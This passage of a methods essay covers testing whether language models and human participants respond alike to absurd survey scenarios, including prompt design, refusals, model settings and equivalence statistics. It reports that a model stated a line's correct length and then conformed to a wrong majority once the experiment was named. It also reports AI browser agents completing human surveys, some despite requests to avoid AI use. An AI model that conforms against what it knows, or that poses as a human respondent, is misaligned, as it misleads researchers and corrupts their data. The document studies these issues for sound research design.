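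Adding versions makes each comparison less precise. Dividing 1,001 people among four versions instead of two reduces each group from about 500 people to about 250. Halving the groups multiplies the standard error of each comparison by √2, or about 1.4, so an error of 0.10 points becomes 0.14. The smell item's effect of 0.26 in people would then no longer be significant. A survey with four versions therefore needs about twice as many people to measure each difference as precisely as a survey with two.

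The absurd versions should differ from each other in something that matters to anyone who accepts the premise, unlike the Columbia pairs, whose differences are arbitrary. If the writer can say in advance which version should get the higher rating, and why, a shift in that direction is evidence that participants followed the premise, and a shift in the other direction is also informative.

### Outcome questions that give away the answer

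Participants can answer some outcome questions by matching words, without imagining that they are the object described. In the version of the mirror item where the reflection is 11 minutes late, people who look at the mirror "don't see themselves", and it reflects "only temporal shadows". The question is "How authentic do you feel?" Authentic means genuine, and the description is full of things that are not what they seem, so a low number is the obvious answer. In the version set in a world without photons, the mirror has "the capacity" to reflect, which sounds more positive.

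The mirrors produced larger effects than the other two absurd pairs, but the reason is unclear. People may have reasoned that an outdated reflection is a kind of deception, or they may have reacted to the word "shadows". Either would lower the rating of the late mirror. The results of Michaelov and colleagues give us reason to worry that models react to the word, but people could do so too.

A simple check is to show the two texts to a separate group, tell them not to imagine anything, and ask how well the wording of each goes with the word "authentic". If their ratings differ as much as those in the main survey, the item can produce that difference without imagination. A better solution is to write the item so that word-matching and reasoning lead to opposite answers. The outcome question should then be about something the scenario never mentions but ordinary knowledge can settle, since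 Byrne's participants were most decided about impossible premises of that kind.

### Asking participants what they did

People often answer questions they cannot make sense of, so it is hard to tell from a rating alone how they reached it. A few further questions help, but only if they come after the rating, because asking them earlier could change what participants imagine.

**Difficulty.** Lepori and colleagues used existing ratings, on a seven-point scale, of how easy people found it to visualise a sentence. Asking about visualising suits a scenario about a mirror better than one about a noisy smell, which can't be seen. The question "How easy or difficult was it to imagine this situation?" works for both.

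A question about an absurd scenario needs an "I could not imagine this" option. Williamson and colleagues asked people to choose colours for sounds. Most people see no colours when they hear sounds, so the researchers offered "no colour" as an answer and told participants they could choose it as many times as they liked. Participants given an absurd scenario need the same reassurance, or they may treat the option as an admission of failure.

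A **comprehension check** is a question about a detail given in the text, such as how late the mirror's reflection is. A wrong answer suggests that the participant did not read carefully. But she can remember "11 minutes" and still think the scenario is silly, so a right answer does not show that she went along with the premise.

In **an open explanation**, participants describe what they pictured and how they chose their rating. This can reveal substitution that a rating alone would not show. However, the answers take time to read and classify, and they may be inaccurate, because people can make up a reason afterwards and a model can write a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it produced the number.

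### Scoring consequences

Researchers can also ask what would follow from the premise rather than how it would feel. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in one part of Whiteboard, a benchmark used to test 79 models. The prompt makes one thing impossible but keeps physics, biology and institutions otherwise normal. The model then lists twelve consequences, some immediate and some further off, and explains how each follows. Software scores how far the answers go beyond the obvious, then multiplies this by a measure of how well they respect the premise, so inventive answers that break it score low.

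One premise is that every cup remembers the last drink poured into it. A model answered that people would stop sharing cups, baristas would check a cup's memory before refilling it, and parents would throw away cups that had held something their child was allergic to. Tang and colleagues rated this answer highly and found no broken rules. Another premise is that footsteps glow faintly for one minute. A model proposed floors that make the glow brighter or dimmer, and security systems that detect it. The researchers counted this as adding magic that the premise does not allow. That seems harsh, since a camera can record anything that glows. The scoring depends a lot on someone's judgement of what follows from the premise.

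Answers about consequences are harder to produce from word associations alone than a single rating, and a model can give them without claiming to feel anything. But they measure how well someone reasons from the premise, not how readily they accept it. The task also has no human answers to compare with the models', because people only rated what the models wrote. For a survey, one short question about a consequence is enough. The line saying that everything else stays normal is also worth copying, because it tells participants which facts they may rely on.

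### A worked example

The following item is an illustration that nobody has run, and its predicted ratings are invented. The premise is physically impossible, but the participant stays human, and anyone familiar with shadows can work out what would happen.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Longer is heavier | Imagine that your shadow has weight, and you have to pull it along when you walk. The longer your shadow is, the more it weighs. At its lightest it weighs almost nothing. At its heaviest it weighs as much as a full suitcase. Everything else in the world is normal. You have been walking across a flat, open beach for ten minutes. The sun is almost directly overhead. |
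| Longer is lighter | The same text, with "the less it weighs" in place of "the more it weighs". |
| Plausible | Imagine that you are pulling a full suitcase. You have been walking across a flat, open beach for ten minutes. The sun is almost directly overhead. |
| No scenario | (Only the first question below.) |

A high sun makes shadows short. A short shadow is light in the first version, so the walk should be easy, but heavy in the second, so the walk should be tiring. The wording alone suggests the reverse, because "more it weighs" in the first version sounds more tiring than "less it weighs" in the second.

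Participants answer these questions in order and cannot go back:

1. How tired do you feel? (1 = not at all, 7 = very tired)
2. What did you picture, and how did you choose your rating? Please write a sentence or two.
3. On this walk, how heavy is your shadow? (1 = almost weightless, 7 = as heavy as a full suitcase)
4. According to the description, when does your shadow weigh the most? (When it is longest / When it is shortest / Its weight never changes / I don't remember)
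5. How easy or difficult was it to imagine this situation? (1 = very easy, 7 = very difficult, or "I could not imagine this". You can choose this last answer if you genuinely could not.)
6. Have you ever experienced, read about or seen anything like this situation? (No / Yes, please describe it)

The suitcase group skips question 3, the short question about consequences, and question 4, the comprehension check. The group with no scenario answers only question 1.

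The table gives the average answers to expect if every participant behaved the same way. It assumes that people who see no scenario rate their tiredness at 3.

| What the participant does | Tired: longer is heavier | Tired: longer is lighter | Tired: suitcase | Tired: no scenario | Weight of shadow (question 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the premise and works out what follows | 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3 | Low, then high |
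| Works out what follows but reports their own tiredness | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Low, then high |
| Ignores the premise because it is absurd | 3 | 3 | 5.5 | 3 | No difference |
| Imagines pulling an ordinary heavy load | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3 | High in both |
| Reacts to "more" and "less" | 5 | 4 | 5.5 | 3 | High, then low |
| Gives the middle answer to any question about feelings | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Any pattern |

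The original obedience idea predicts that models' answers will match the first row and people's answers the third. If both match the first row, people went along with the absurd instruction as readily as the models did. With only the two shadow versions and no question 3, four of the six rows would show a condition effect of zero.

Some answers could still be misread. A participant who accepts the premise but thinks a high sun makes long shadows will answer like someone reacting to the words "more" and "less", and only her explanation in question 2 is likely to reveal the mistake. Another might ignore the shadow but still imagine the beach, and feel a little tired from walking on sand for ten minutes. A fifth version with only the walk would show how much of the tiredness comes from the sand. The premise also needs testing beforehand, because readers who remember Peter Pan's detachable shadow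 may find it less absurd than intended.

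## Giving people and models the same test

Giving people and digital twins the same test is difficult mainly because a twin must also answer as a particular person. If a twin is asked to imagine being an echo and rates its contentment at 4, we can't tell from the rating whether it disregarded the scenario or imitated a person who would.

Peng and colleagues' prompt tells the model to answer "as if you are the person described" in the profile. It also tells the model to follow instructions carefully "regarding the format of your answer", but mentions no other kind of instruction. The request to imagine being an echo comes later, inside the survey, so the model could treat it as something the person could accept or ignore.

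The profiles may have had little influence. Over the whole study, the twins' answers differed by an average of 25% of the scale from those of the people they imitated, but by only 17.5% from the answers GPT-4.1 gave with an empty profile. So a twin of someone who scoffs at silly questions may have answered much as GPT-4.1 would for anybody.

### Three ways to ask a model

Running the same scenario with different prompts helps to separate the two instructions.

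| Set-up | What the prompt adds to the scenario | What a condition effect near zero could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | Nothing except the answer format | The model ignored the premise, found the versions alike or disclaimed all feelings |
| Predicting a person | A description of someone and a request for that person's answer | The model expects this person to ignore the premise or find the versions alike |
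| Imagining the scenario | A request to accept the premise and answer from inside it | The model could not or would not do so, or it found the versions alike |

Removing the persona from a prompt isn't always enough to test a bare model. *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (2025), which tested models for conspiracy beliefs, used one prompt with a persona and one without. The persona prompt asked the model to "predict how this individual would answer", and the other prompt also asked for a prediction, without saying whose answer to predict. The empty profile in the Columbia study has a similar flaw, since the prompt asks for the answers of "the person described" but gives no description. To test a bare model, the experimenter should send only the scenario, the question and the scale.

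The imagining set-up is a benchmark for the other two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the choice of mirror shifts a model's ratings by 1.4 points when the prompt tells it to accept the premise, and by 0.6 when it answers as a twin. The mirrors can evidently affect the model's ratings, and the instruction to be someone else reduces their effect. If the shift is 0.6 both times, the persona is probably not the reason the twin's shift is small. Some of the human participants should also be told to accept the premise, because otherwise a difference between people and models could come from that extra encouragement.

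### When one detail changes the others

Suppose a shop charges more for cola to half its customers, chosen at random. Those customers are, on average, the same sort of people as the rest, and they are in the same shop. A model given the same test has to fill in the buyer and the shop from the prompt, so a higher price may also change what kind of buyer and shop it fills in.

Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, showed this with 40 grocery products. They varied each product's price from zero to twice the normal amount and asked GPT-4o mini to fill in facts the prompt left out. As the price rose, the model gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing brand, and a later expiry date. These guesses would be sensible in a real shop, where prices tend to rise together, but the experimenters wanted to change only one price.

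The researchers then asked the model whether it would buy each product, and put the same questions to about 1,000 Americans. People bought less as prices rose. The model's purchases first rose with the price and then fell, even when the researchers left out the price of zero. In the notation of causal inference, the experimenter wants

P(purchase | do(price)),

the chance of a purchase when someone sets the price from outside. The model may instead be estimating

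P(purchase | price),

the chance of a purchase in situations where the price happens to be at that level. A blinded prompt, which does not mention the experiment, fits both questions. No model can answer both correctly with the same reply if the correct answers differ.

Filling the gaps with more detail can make a model's answers less like people's. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a rival to Coca-Cola at $8.26, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost that much or less, and never when it cost more. Real shoppers are less attentive to price. The researchers also described the customers more fully. With 14 demographic facts, the model's purchase rates were off by an average of 0.225, where 1 is the largest possible error. Adding a measure of how freely the person spends money cut the error to 0.097, but it rose to 0.193 when the description covered 30 traits.

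An absurd scenario leaves far more unstated than a price tag does. "You can hear certain smells" might read like the start of a superhero story, and "You can smell certain sounds" like a leaflet about synaesthesia. A bare model could then answer as a hero in one version and as a patient in the other, and the difference in their feelings of power would come from the change of character. With human participants, random assignment gives each version to a similar mix of people. A twin's profile partly solves this problem by fixing the person's traits, but it doesn't fix their mood that day.

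The argument applies only partly here, however, because people also fill gaps in an imagined scenario. They may decide that the early echo is lonely and the simultaneous one is not, and such inferences are part of the effect the experimenter wants to measure. But the model should not change facts that the scenario could not change in a real participant, such as her age or how content she felt before reading it. The experimenter can check for this with Gui and Toubia's method, by giving the model each version and asking it to fill in the participant's age, occupation and mood before the survey. If the answers differ between versions, the model may be changing the participant along with the scenario.

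Gui and Toubia's remedy is to describe the experiment in the prompt. Their unblinded prompt states that the price is "randomly and uniformly drawn" from a given range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the design. This reduced the error in every GPT model they tested, by 1% to more than 60%. GPT-4o mini's error fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still large. The new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers, so some of the improvement may have come from that.

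For an absurd scenario, the added text might be "Each participant read one of two texts, chosen at random, and did not know about the other. Predict this participant's rating." This suits a model predicting a person but is awkward for one asked to imagine being an echo, because it makes the model an observer of the experiment. It also suggests that the experimenter expects the wording to matter, so it is best to run the test both with and without the added text.

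### Recognising the experiment

When a prompt is recognizable as an experiment, a model may produce whatever result such experiments usually find. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026), an independent researcher, tested for this by running several versions of classic psychology experiments on models. The prompts either named the experiment or presented the same task as routine, and they used either the textbook materials or invented content with the same structure. Bose also gave the models an agreeable persona, a disagreeable one or none. He released 41,904 trials.

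One of the experiments is Solomon Asch's test of conformity, in which several people give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120B, a freely downloadable OpenAI model, without a persona. Zero means no effect. The human figures are Bose's estimates from earlier research.

| Effect | People | Textbook task, unnamed | Textbook task, named | Invented task, unnamed | Invented task, named |
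|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: share of answers that follow a wrong majority | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Anchoring: how far an estimate moves towards a number just mentioned | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing: extra preference for a sure option when the prompt describes gains instead of losses | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Sunk cost: extra willingness to continue a failing project after investing in it | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

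Naming the Asch experiment turned a model that never conformed into one that usually did. In some replies it stated the correct length and then went along with the group. Two smaller Llama models hardly conformed with or without the name. When Bose named the experiment and made the model agreeable, the larger Llama conformed 46% of the time on the textbook task but only 4% on the invented one. One would expect this difference if the model was recalling the famous version.

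Bose acknowledges that his evidence is limited. He ran every experiment except Asch's on a single model, at one temperature, and each comparison between textbook and invented content rests on very few scenarios. He also did not test giving a task the wrong name, so the name alone may work as an instruction, since mentioning a conformity experiment in a prompt is close to asking for conformity.

A model can't answer new absurd items by reciting a published result, but it can still recognize that it is in a psychology experiment. The framing effect was also larger on invented content. In the anchoring tests, the anchor had no effect when the model could already give the true quantity, but when the quantity was invented, the model more or less repeated the number it had just been given. Bose points out that this may be reasonable, because the prompt contained no other information. Absurd scenarios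 are also invented, so a stray number or loaded word in one could have an outsized effect on a model's rating.

In a test of whether receiving a favour makes a model more willing to return one, the agreeable persona always helped and the disagreeable one almost never did, with or without the favour. Using twins carries a similar risk, because a strongly worded profile could by itself make a twin give both echoes the same rating.

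An experimenter can check whether a model knows an item by asking it in a separate session. *CogGym* (2026) did this for 175 experiments, showing models the materials without names and asking for the paper's title, authors and year, along with a confidence estimate. But recognition does not necessarily distort the answers. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) found no relation between how often models recognised a study and how well they reproduced its results, and the models did worst on the best-known experiments. Its controls covered only some of the studies and could not rule out every influence of earlier exposure.

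### Settings that change the answer

Before collecting any ratings, the experimenter must choose a model, a temperature, how much the model may reason, how much to tell it about each person, and whether to ask the questions together or one at a time. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tried 252 combinations of such choices on data from 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one about racial preferences and one about whether the world is just. The correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26 among the people and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the simulated samples.

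Small changes had large effects on the correlation. One combination, using GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, gave 0.24, which was almost exactly right. Changing only the temperature gave 0.17 at 0, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

Part of this error reflects the small human sample. When Cummins split the 85 people at random into halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, so the human figure is uncertain. But he found a similar spread when he repeated a well-known study of American voters with 500 people and 66 combinations of settings. Agreement between the human and simulated data ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the original simulation, so both enthusiasts and sceptics could have found a defensible setting that supported their view.

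Cummins measured correlations, not condition effects, so we can't tell from his results how much these choices would change the ratings of echoes and mirrors. But the results do show that one combination is not enough, and he advises researchers to specify their main combination and the plausible alternatives in advance, then report the results for all of them.

Settings that best match people's ordinary answers may not match how people react when the scenario changes. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) selected its prompts by how well they matched the answers of participants who had received no treatment, and concluded that such a match doesn't show that a model can estimate a treatment's effect. In the same way, a model could match people's average contentment when imagining being an echo, yet react quite differently from them when the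 echo comes early.

Experimenters can't control every setting. Peng and colleagues ran DeepSeek's R1 at a temperature of 0 but GPT-5 at 1, because OpenAI's interface allowed no other value. Any difference between those models' results may therefore partly reflect the difference in temperature. Experimenters should at least record the exact dated version of each model, since a company may replace a model with another under the same name.

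Each prompt needs several runs at any temperature above 0. Gui and Toubia generally used 50. Repeated runs measure how much one model's answers vary, but 50 runs are not equivalent to 50 participants. At a temperature of 0 with no personal details, some of Cummins's models gave the same number for the entire sample.

The survey's layout should match too. The Columbia prompt contained a whole survey with blanks for all the answers, so the mirrors scenario was already in the prompt when a twin rated the echo scenario. If people see one scenario per page and cannot look ahead, the model should also receive one scenario at a time.

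### Keeping the refusals

A model's reply that it is an AI and cannot feel powerful counts as a result, but software that discards the reply and asks again will usually get a number. If a model declines 30% of the time and the software makes up to four attempts, the chance of getting a rating is 1 − 0.3⁴, or 99.2%, so a model that often objects will appear to cooperate almost every time. Peng and colleagues' software retried, which is reasonable for a study of how closely twins match people but less so for a test of obedience.

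Bose nearly lost one of his main findings in a similar way. In one experiment, the model had to divide points between two groups that differed only in something trivial. It often refused, but his software classified the refusals as badly formatted answers because it searched for phrases with straight apostrophes and the model had used curly ones. After he fixed this, the results showed that the model without a persona refused 24% of the time when the prompt named the experiment and the groups were admirers of the painters Klee and Kandinsky. With either persona, it refused about 2% of the time. For groups assigned by a coin toss, naming the experiment made refusals less common rather than more.

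When refusals are this uneven, the remaining ratings come from different selections of replies, so comparing them can be misleading. Cummins likewise treats refusals as part of how well a combination of settings performs. In his study of voters, 13 of the 66 combinations produced too few usable answers for the full analysis, and some models refused to guess a person's gender, age or race.

For an absurd scenario, the experimenter should save the first reply in full and sort it into one of these categories:

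- a rating alone
- a rating with a disclaimer, such as "I have no feelings, but I would say 4"
- an objection or refusal without a rating
- a reply that is broken or unreadable

The experimenter should retry a prompt only when the reply is broken, and should keep the original reply. A format that accepts only a number will hide most disclaimers, so the model's response form should also include an optional comment box and the same "I could not imagine this" option that people have. The experimenter should count each category of reply separately for each version of the scenario, because a model's replies may contain objections more often when the scenario involves being a mirror than when it involves hearing smells.

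### People who answer with a chatbot

Some of the human participants may have used AI to write their answers. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, and recorded their typing, copying and pasting. They flagged anyone who copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted in at least ten from elsewhere, who pasted text into every open question, or who admitted using AI. Among people taking the basic survey, they flagged 8% on Prolific, where the Columbia researchers found their participants, and 84% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

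The Prolific figure represents only four people out of 50, and nobody knows for certain which of the flagged answers a chatbot wrote. Still, a simple calculation shows how such rates would affect a comparison. Suppose a change of scenario shifts people's ratings by 0.9 points and a chatbot's by 0.5. If 8% of participants use the chatbot for their ratings, the measured human effect is 0.87, which hardly matters. If 84% do, it is 0.56, and most of the measured difference between people and the chatbot disappears.

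A rating takes one click, so few people would consult a chatbot for it. People are more tempted to use one when the survey asks them to explain what they pictured, but these written answers also make chatbot use easier to detect. Xu and Malkin asked participants who they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected chatbot users, 16 chose a scientist or technologist. Only one of the other 153 participants did, and they often named a relative or a friend. When asked for the shape of a red ball, most suspected users wrote that it was a sphere or spherical, while most of the others called it round or a circle.

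Some traditional checks were less useful. Suspected chatbot users finished no faster than others, and they did worse on a comprehension question that any current chatbot could answer, perhaps because they clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without reading. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk led to many one-word or irrelevant answers. On Prolific, the number of flagged participants fell from four to none after a polite request not to use AI, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

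AI agents that operate a web browser can complete a survey without a human typing. Xu and Malkin tested three in February 2026. Google's Gemini agent refused to complete the survey in all 90 attempts. Anthropic's Claude agent completed 35 of 60 attempts when the survey did not ask participants to avoid AI, and none of 30 when it did. Perplexity's agent completed 7 of 30 attempts when the survey made this request, but each time it selected the option saying it could not guarantee it would avoid AI. When asked at the end, the agents nearly always said they were AI, although users might be able to instruct them to say otherwise.

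Researchers running an absurd-scenario survey should therefore ask people at the start not to use AI, then ask at the end whether they did, assuring them that the answer will not affect their pay. The researchers should also record copying and pasting, and tell participants that they are doing so. Typing records can also reveal some agents, since Claude's agent filled in text without producing any of the keyboard signals that a person's typing creates.

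## Analysing the answers

An experiment with absurd scenarios produces ratings from 1 to 7, some from people and some from models. Most of the analysis is subtraction, but the conclusion can change with the handling of plus and minus signs, the units and the number of scenarios, as in the Columbia results for echoes, smells and mirrors. The condition effects, standard errors and p-values for that survey come from Peng and colleagues. The calculations based on them here are new and use rounded figures, so the last digit may be slightly off.

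### Four averages and a regression

The interaction for a pair of scenarios combines four average ratings:

(people A − people B) − (models A − models B)

For the mirrors this is 0.88 − 0.56 = 0.32, which the researchers' unrounded data put at 0.33.

They obtained the interaction from a mixed-effects regression, which also estimates its standard error. For one pair of scenarios, such a regression describes each rating as a sum:

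rating = b₀ + b₁ × version + b₂ × group + b₃ × version × group + pair + error

Suppose version is 1 for A and 0 for B, and group is 1 for a person and 0 for a twin. The twins' average for version B is b₀. Switching a twin to version A adds b₁, the condition effect in twins. Switching a person to version A adds b₁ + b₃, so the interaction, b₃, is the difference between the condition effects in people and twins.

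The regression is "mixed" because some of its terms are the same for everyone while others vary. Here the varying term is "pair", a number for each person and their twin that raises or lowers the ratings of both. Without it, the analysis would treat 1,001 people and their 1,001 twins as 2,002 unrelated participants. A bare model has no human partner, so its ratings don't need this term.

A standard regression of this kind also assumes that people's ratings vary as much as the twins' do, which is often false. In the everyday scenario about lying in bed, the standard deviation was about 1.5 for people's ratings and between 0.7 and 0.9 for the twins', but the published standard error of the condition effect is 0.07 for both groups. Calculated separately for each group, with about 500 participants per version, it is 0.09 for people and 0.05 for twins. The published standard errors are also the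 same for people and twins in each absurd pair, so they may be too small for people and too large for twins. Letting the regression estimate a separate spread for each group avoids the problem.

### Keeping or dropping the signs

The echo effects in people and twins differ by 0.28 with the signs kept, but by only 0.02 with the signs removed, which compares the size of the effects and ignores their direction.

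The signed comparison tests whether a change of wording has the same effect on people and models. It is the right comparison for judging whether a model can stand in for people, and the twins did badly on it. For the echoes, the twins' effect differed from people's by 0.28, whereas a model that gave both echoes the same average rating would have been off by 0.13. For the smells, the twins were off by 0.45, and a model that gave both smells the same average rating would have been off by only 0.26.

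The unsigned comparison tests whether the wording changes people's and models' answers by the same amount, regardless of direction. It suits a test of the obedience idea when nobody has predicted a direction. Peng and colleagues chose this comparison only after seeing the crossovers, but it is better to choose it in advance.

Whether the signed difference of 0.28 is more than chance depends on a detail of the design. If the effects in people and twins were independent, each with a standard error of 0.11, the standard error of their difference would be

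√(0.11² + 0.11²) = 0.156

and 0.28 would be 1.8 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 that significance requires. But each twin saw the same version as its person. Anything that raises both their ratings disappears when one is subtracted from the other, which makes the difference more precise. Allowing for this and for rounding, 0.28 is between about 1.9 and 2.15 standard errors, in keeping with the borderline significance of the original interaction. Once the signs are removed, the shared part of the ratings adds up instead of cancelling, which explains why the re-coded comparison has a larger standard error, 0.16.

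### The noise floor

Removing the signs has a cost. Signed effects that arise by chance average out to zero over many experiments, because some are positive and some negative. Unsigned effects can't average out, since none of them is negative. If the true effect is zero, the average size of the measured effect is

√(2/π) × standard error ≈ 0.8 × standard error

With a standard error of 0.11, this noise floor is about 0.09. The echo effects of 0.13 and 0.15 are not far above it, so people and twins may look similar mainly because both effects are mostly noise.

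Choosing the signs from the data also distorts the test of the difference. If neither group truly reacted to the echoes, both unsigned effects would probably be small and therefore close together. The re-coded test would then give a significant result only about 0.2% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Its p-value of .892 for the echoes was almost bound to be large.

If the noise floor differs between groups, it creates a false gap in sensitivity. Suppose the standard error is 0.11 for people but 0.04 for a model, because the model's answers vary less or the experimenter ran it many more times. Even if neither reacts to the wording, people will show an average unsigned effect of 0.09 and the model will show one of 0.03.

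Repeated runs directly measure a model's noise. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires as 100 Lithuanian employees, then changed one detail of each employee's profile and asked again. To see how far answers drift when nothing changes, they also gave most of the models the same 30 profiles 20 times. Drift alone produced an average absolute effect of about 0.09 standard deviations of the change from one run to the next. Switching the employees' gender had a smaller effect than that on seven of the 37 models.

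An analyst can also subtract the noise. The square of a measured effect is too large, on average, by the square of its standard error, so

effect² − (standard error)²

is a fairer measure of squared sensitivity. For the echoes it gives 0.005 for people and 0.010 for twins. Taking square roots returns these to points on the scale, about 0.07 and 0.10. With many scenarios, the analyst should average the corrected squares, including any negative ones, before taking the root.

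The simplest solution is to predict the direction of the effect when writing each scenario, as in the heavy shadow example, and then keep the sign of each measured effect, so that chance effects cancel out over many scenarios.

### Similar, or just imprecise?

With signs removed, the smell item moved people 0.07 points further than twins, with a p-value of .625. It is tempting to conclude that they were equally sensitive, but a large p-value shows only that the experiment did not detect a difference. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, is

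0.07 ± 1.96 × 0.14, or −0.20 to 0.34

The upper end is larger than people's entire reaction to the smells, which was 0.26.

A power calculation leads to the same conclusion. Power is the chance that an experiment detects a true difference of a given size. With a standard error of 0.15, an experiment has 80% power only for gaps of at least 0.42 points (2.8 × 0.15). Detecting a gap of 0.2 points with the same power would take about 4.4 times as many participants, or some 4,400 people and their twins.

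Comparing the p-values for people and twins does not test whether the two groups differ. The smell effect was significant for people (p = .006) and for twins (p = .042). If the twins' effect had been 0.17 instead of 0.19, it would not have been significant, and a careless reader might have reported that only people responded, even though the gap between the groups would have changed by just 0.02.

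To show that two effects are similar, the analyst needs an equivalence test. She first chooses a margin, the largest difference she is willing to call negligible. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) sets out the usual procedure for comparing a model's effect with people's, known as two one-sided tests. One test asks whether the data rule out a difference as large as the margin in one direction, and the other does the same for the opposite direction. The effects count as equivalent only if both tests succeed, which happens when

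size of the difference + 1.645 × standard error < margin

or, in other words, when the whole 90% interval lies within the margin.

The analyst has to choose the margin, because the statistics don't determine it. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a paper on using models to label data, sets it at a fraction, such as half, of the typical variation between human labellers. For an absurd scenario, the analyst can instead base the margin on the size of the effect in the plausible version. If pulling an ordinary suitcase raises people's tiredness by 2.5 points, a gap of half a point between people and models might reasonably count as small. The analyst must fix the margin before seeing the answers, because almost any result would count as equivalent if the margin were wide enough.

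There is a further trap. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, point out that a model that ignores the scenario completely will also pass if people's own effect is small. Such a model has an effect of exactly zero, so it passes whenever

size of people's effect + 1.645 × its standard error < margin

The table applies both formulas to the absurd pairs, with signs removed.

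| Scenario pair | People's effect minus twins' effect | 95% interval | Twins pass if the margin is above | A model that never reacts passes if the margin is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echoes | −0.02 | −0.33 to 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Smells | 0.07 | −0.20 to 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Mirrors | 0.33 | 0.06 to 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.04 |

With a margin of half a point, the twins would be equivalent to people on the echoes and the smells, but so would a model that gave every echo a 4. Only the mirrors moved people enough for a pass to be informative, and there the twins would fail. (Peng and colleagues set no margin, so these are illustrations and not verdicts on their study.)

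Shao and colleagues looked at GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons between conditions in 70 American survey experiments. With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, GPT-4 matched the human effect on 58 of them. A constant prediction of no effect would have matched on 42 of those 58 and failed on the other 16. On average, a model with no real response would have had fewer than two matches where the constant prediction failed. GPT-4 was therefore responding to the experiments, but most of its matches were no evidence of that.

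A further test used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to simulate about 4,000 Americans in an experiment on climate attitudes. Some participants read that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. The message hardly changed people's intentions (0.007 standard deviations) or the model's answers about intentions (0.028), so the two effects were equivalent. Measuring intentions alone would have missed a difference in beliefs about what others think, which the message changed by 0.351 standard deviations in people but only 0.065 in the model's answers.

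Absurd scenarios therefore need a separate test of whether the model reacts at all, preferably in a direction chosen beforehand. By the formula of Shao and colleagues, the human experiment also needs at least about 540 people per version before any independently run model can pass at a margin of 0.1 standard deviations, and about 136 at a margin of 0.2. Running the model more times does not lower these minimums.

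### One significant result in three

The mirror result (p = .019) came from one of three tests. With three independent tests at a threshold of .05, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95³ = 14%

when there are no real differences. The correction that the mirrors narrowly miss, known as the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives .0167.

A method devised by the statistician Sture Holm is less strict overall and protects just as well against false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with .05/3, the next with .05/2 and the largest with .05, stopping at the first one that is too large. Here the smallest p-value is too large, so the result for the mirrors is still not significant. Similarly, in one of the four tests Shao and colleagues planned, a p-value of .013 became .051 after Holm's correction, and they did not count it as significant.

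The correction does not show that the mirror difference is zero. The estimate is still 0.33, and a p-value of .019 is modest evidence before correction and only slightly weaker evidence after it. Under the same correction, the signed interaction would probably lose significance for the echoes, where it is about two standard errors from zero, but keep it for the smells, where it is well over three.

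The number of tests to correct for depends on the claim. Claiming that people and twins differ on at least one absurd pair requires a correction for all three tests. Claiming that people are more sensitive than twins to absurd scenarios in general requires only one test, of the average difference, if the researchers planned it in advance. That test must account for how much scenarios vary.

### Points or standard deviations

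In the self-persuasion task, people moved further than twins in points (6.17 against 2.80). Dividing each figure by the group's own standard deviation reverses the order:

people: 6.17 / 14.80 = 0.42

twins: 2.80 / 2.43 = 1.15

Both calculations are correct. People changed their minds more on average but very unevenly, while nearly all the twins made a similar small adjustment.

A group's own standard deviation is useful for judging how consistent its reaction is and how many answers it takes to detect, but it is a poor basis for deciding which group reacted more, because a group can score highly just by varying little. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran into this problem when they switched employees' profiles between manager and non-manager. The average effect was 1.07 when measured against the spread of the models' own changes, but 0.49 when measured against the spread of real employees' scores.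 The actual difference between managers and other staff was 0.46, so the models seem to exaggerate it greatly on the first measure but get it about right on average on the second.

The researchers recommend dividing effects by the human standard deviation. In that unit, the self-persuasion effects are 0.42 for people and 2.80 / 14.80 = 0.19 for twins, and the ratio between them is the same as in points. Points are easiest to understand when everyone uses the same scale, as with the echoes, smells and mirrors. Human standard deviations are needed to combine a seven-point item with a 100-point one, or to compare results with those of other studies.

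The share of variation that a factor explains has the same weakness as a group's own standard deviation. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the answers of models imitating them. Models may well stereotype people, but this percentage also rises when the answers vary little for other reasons.

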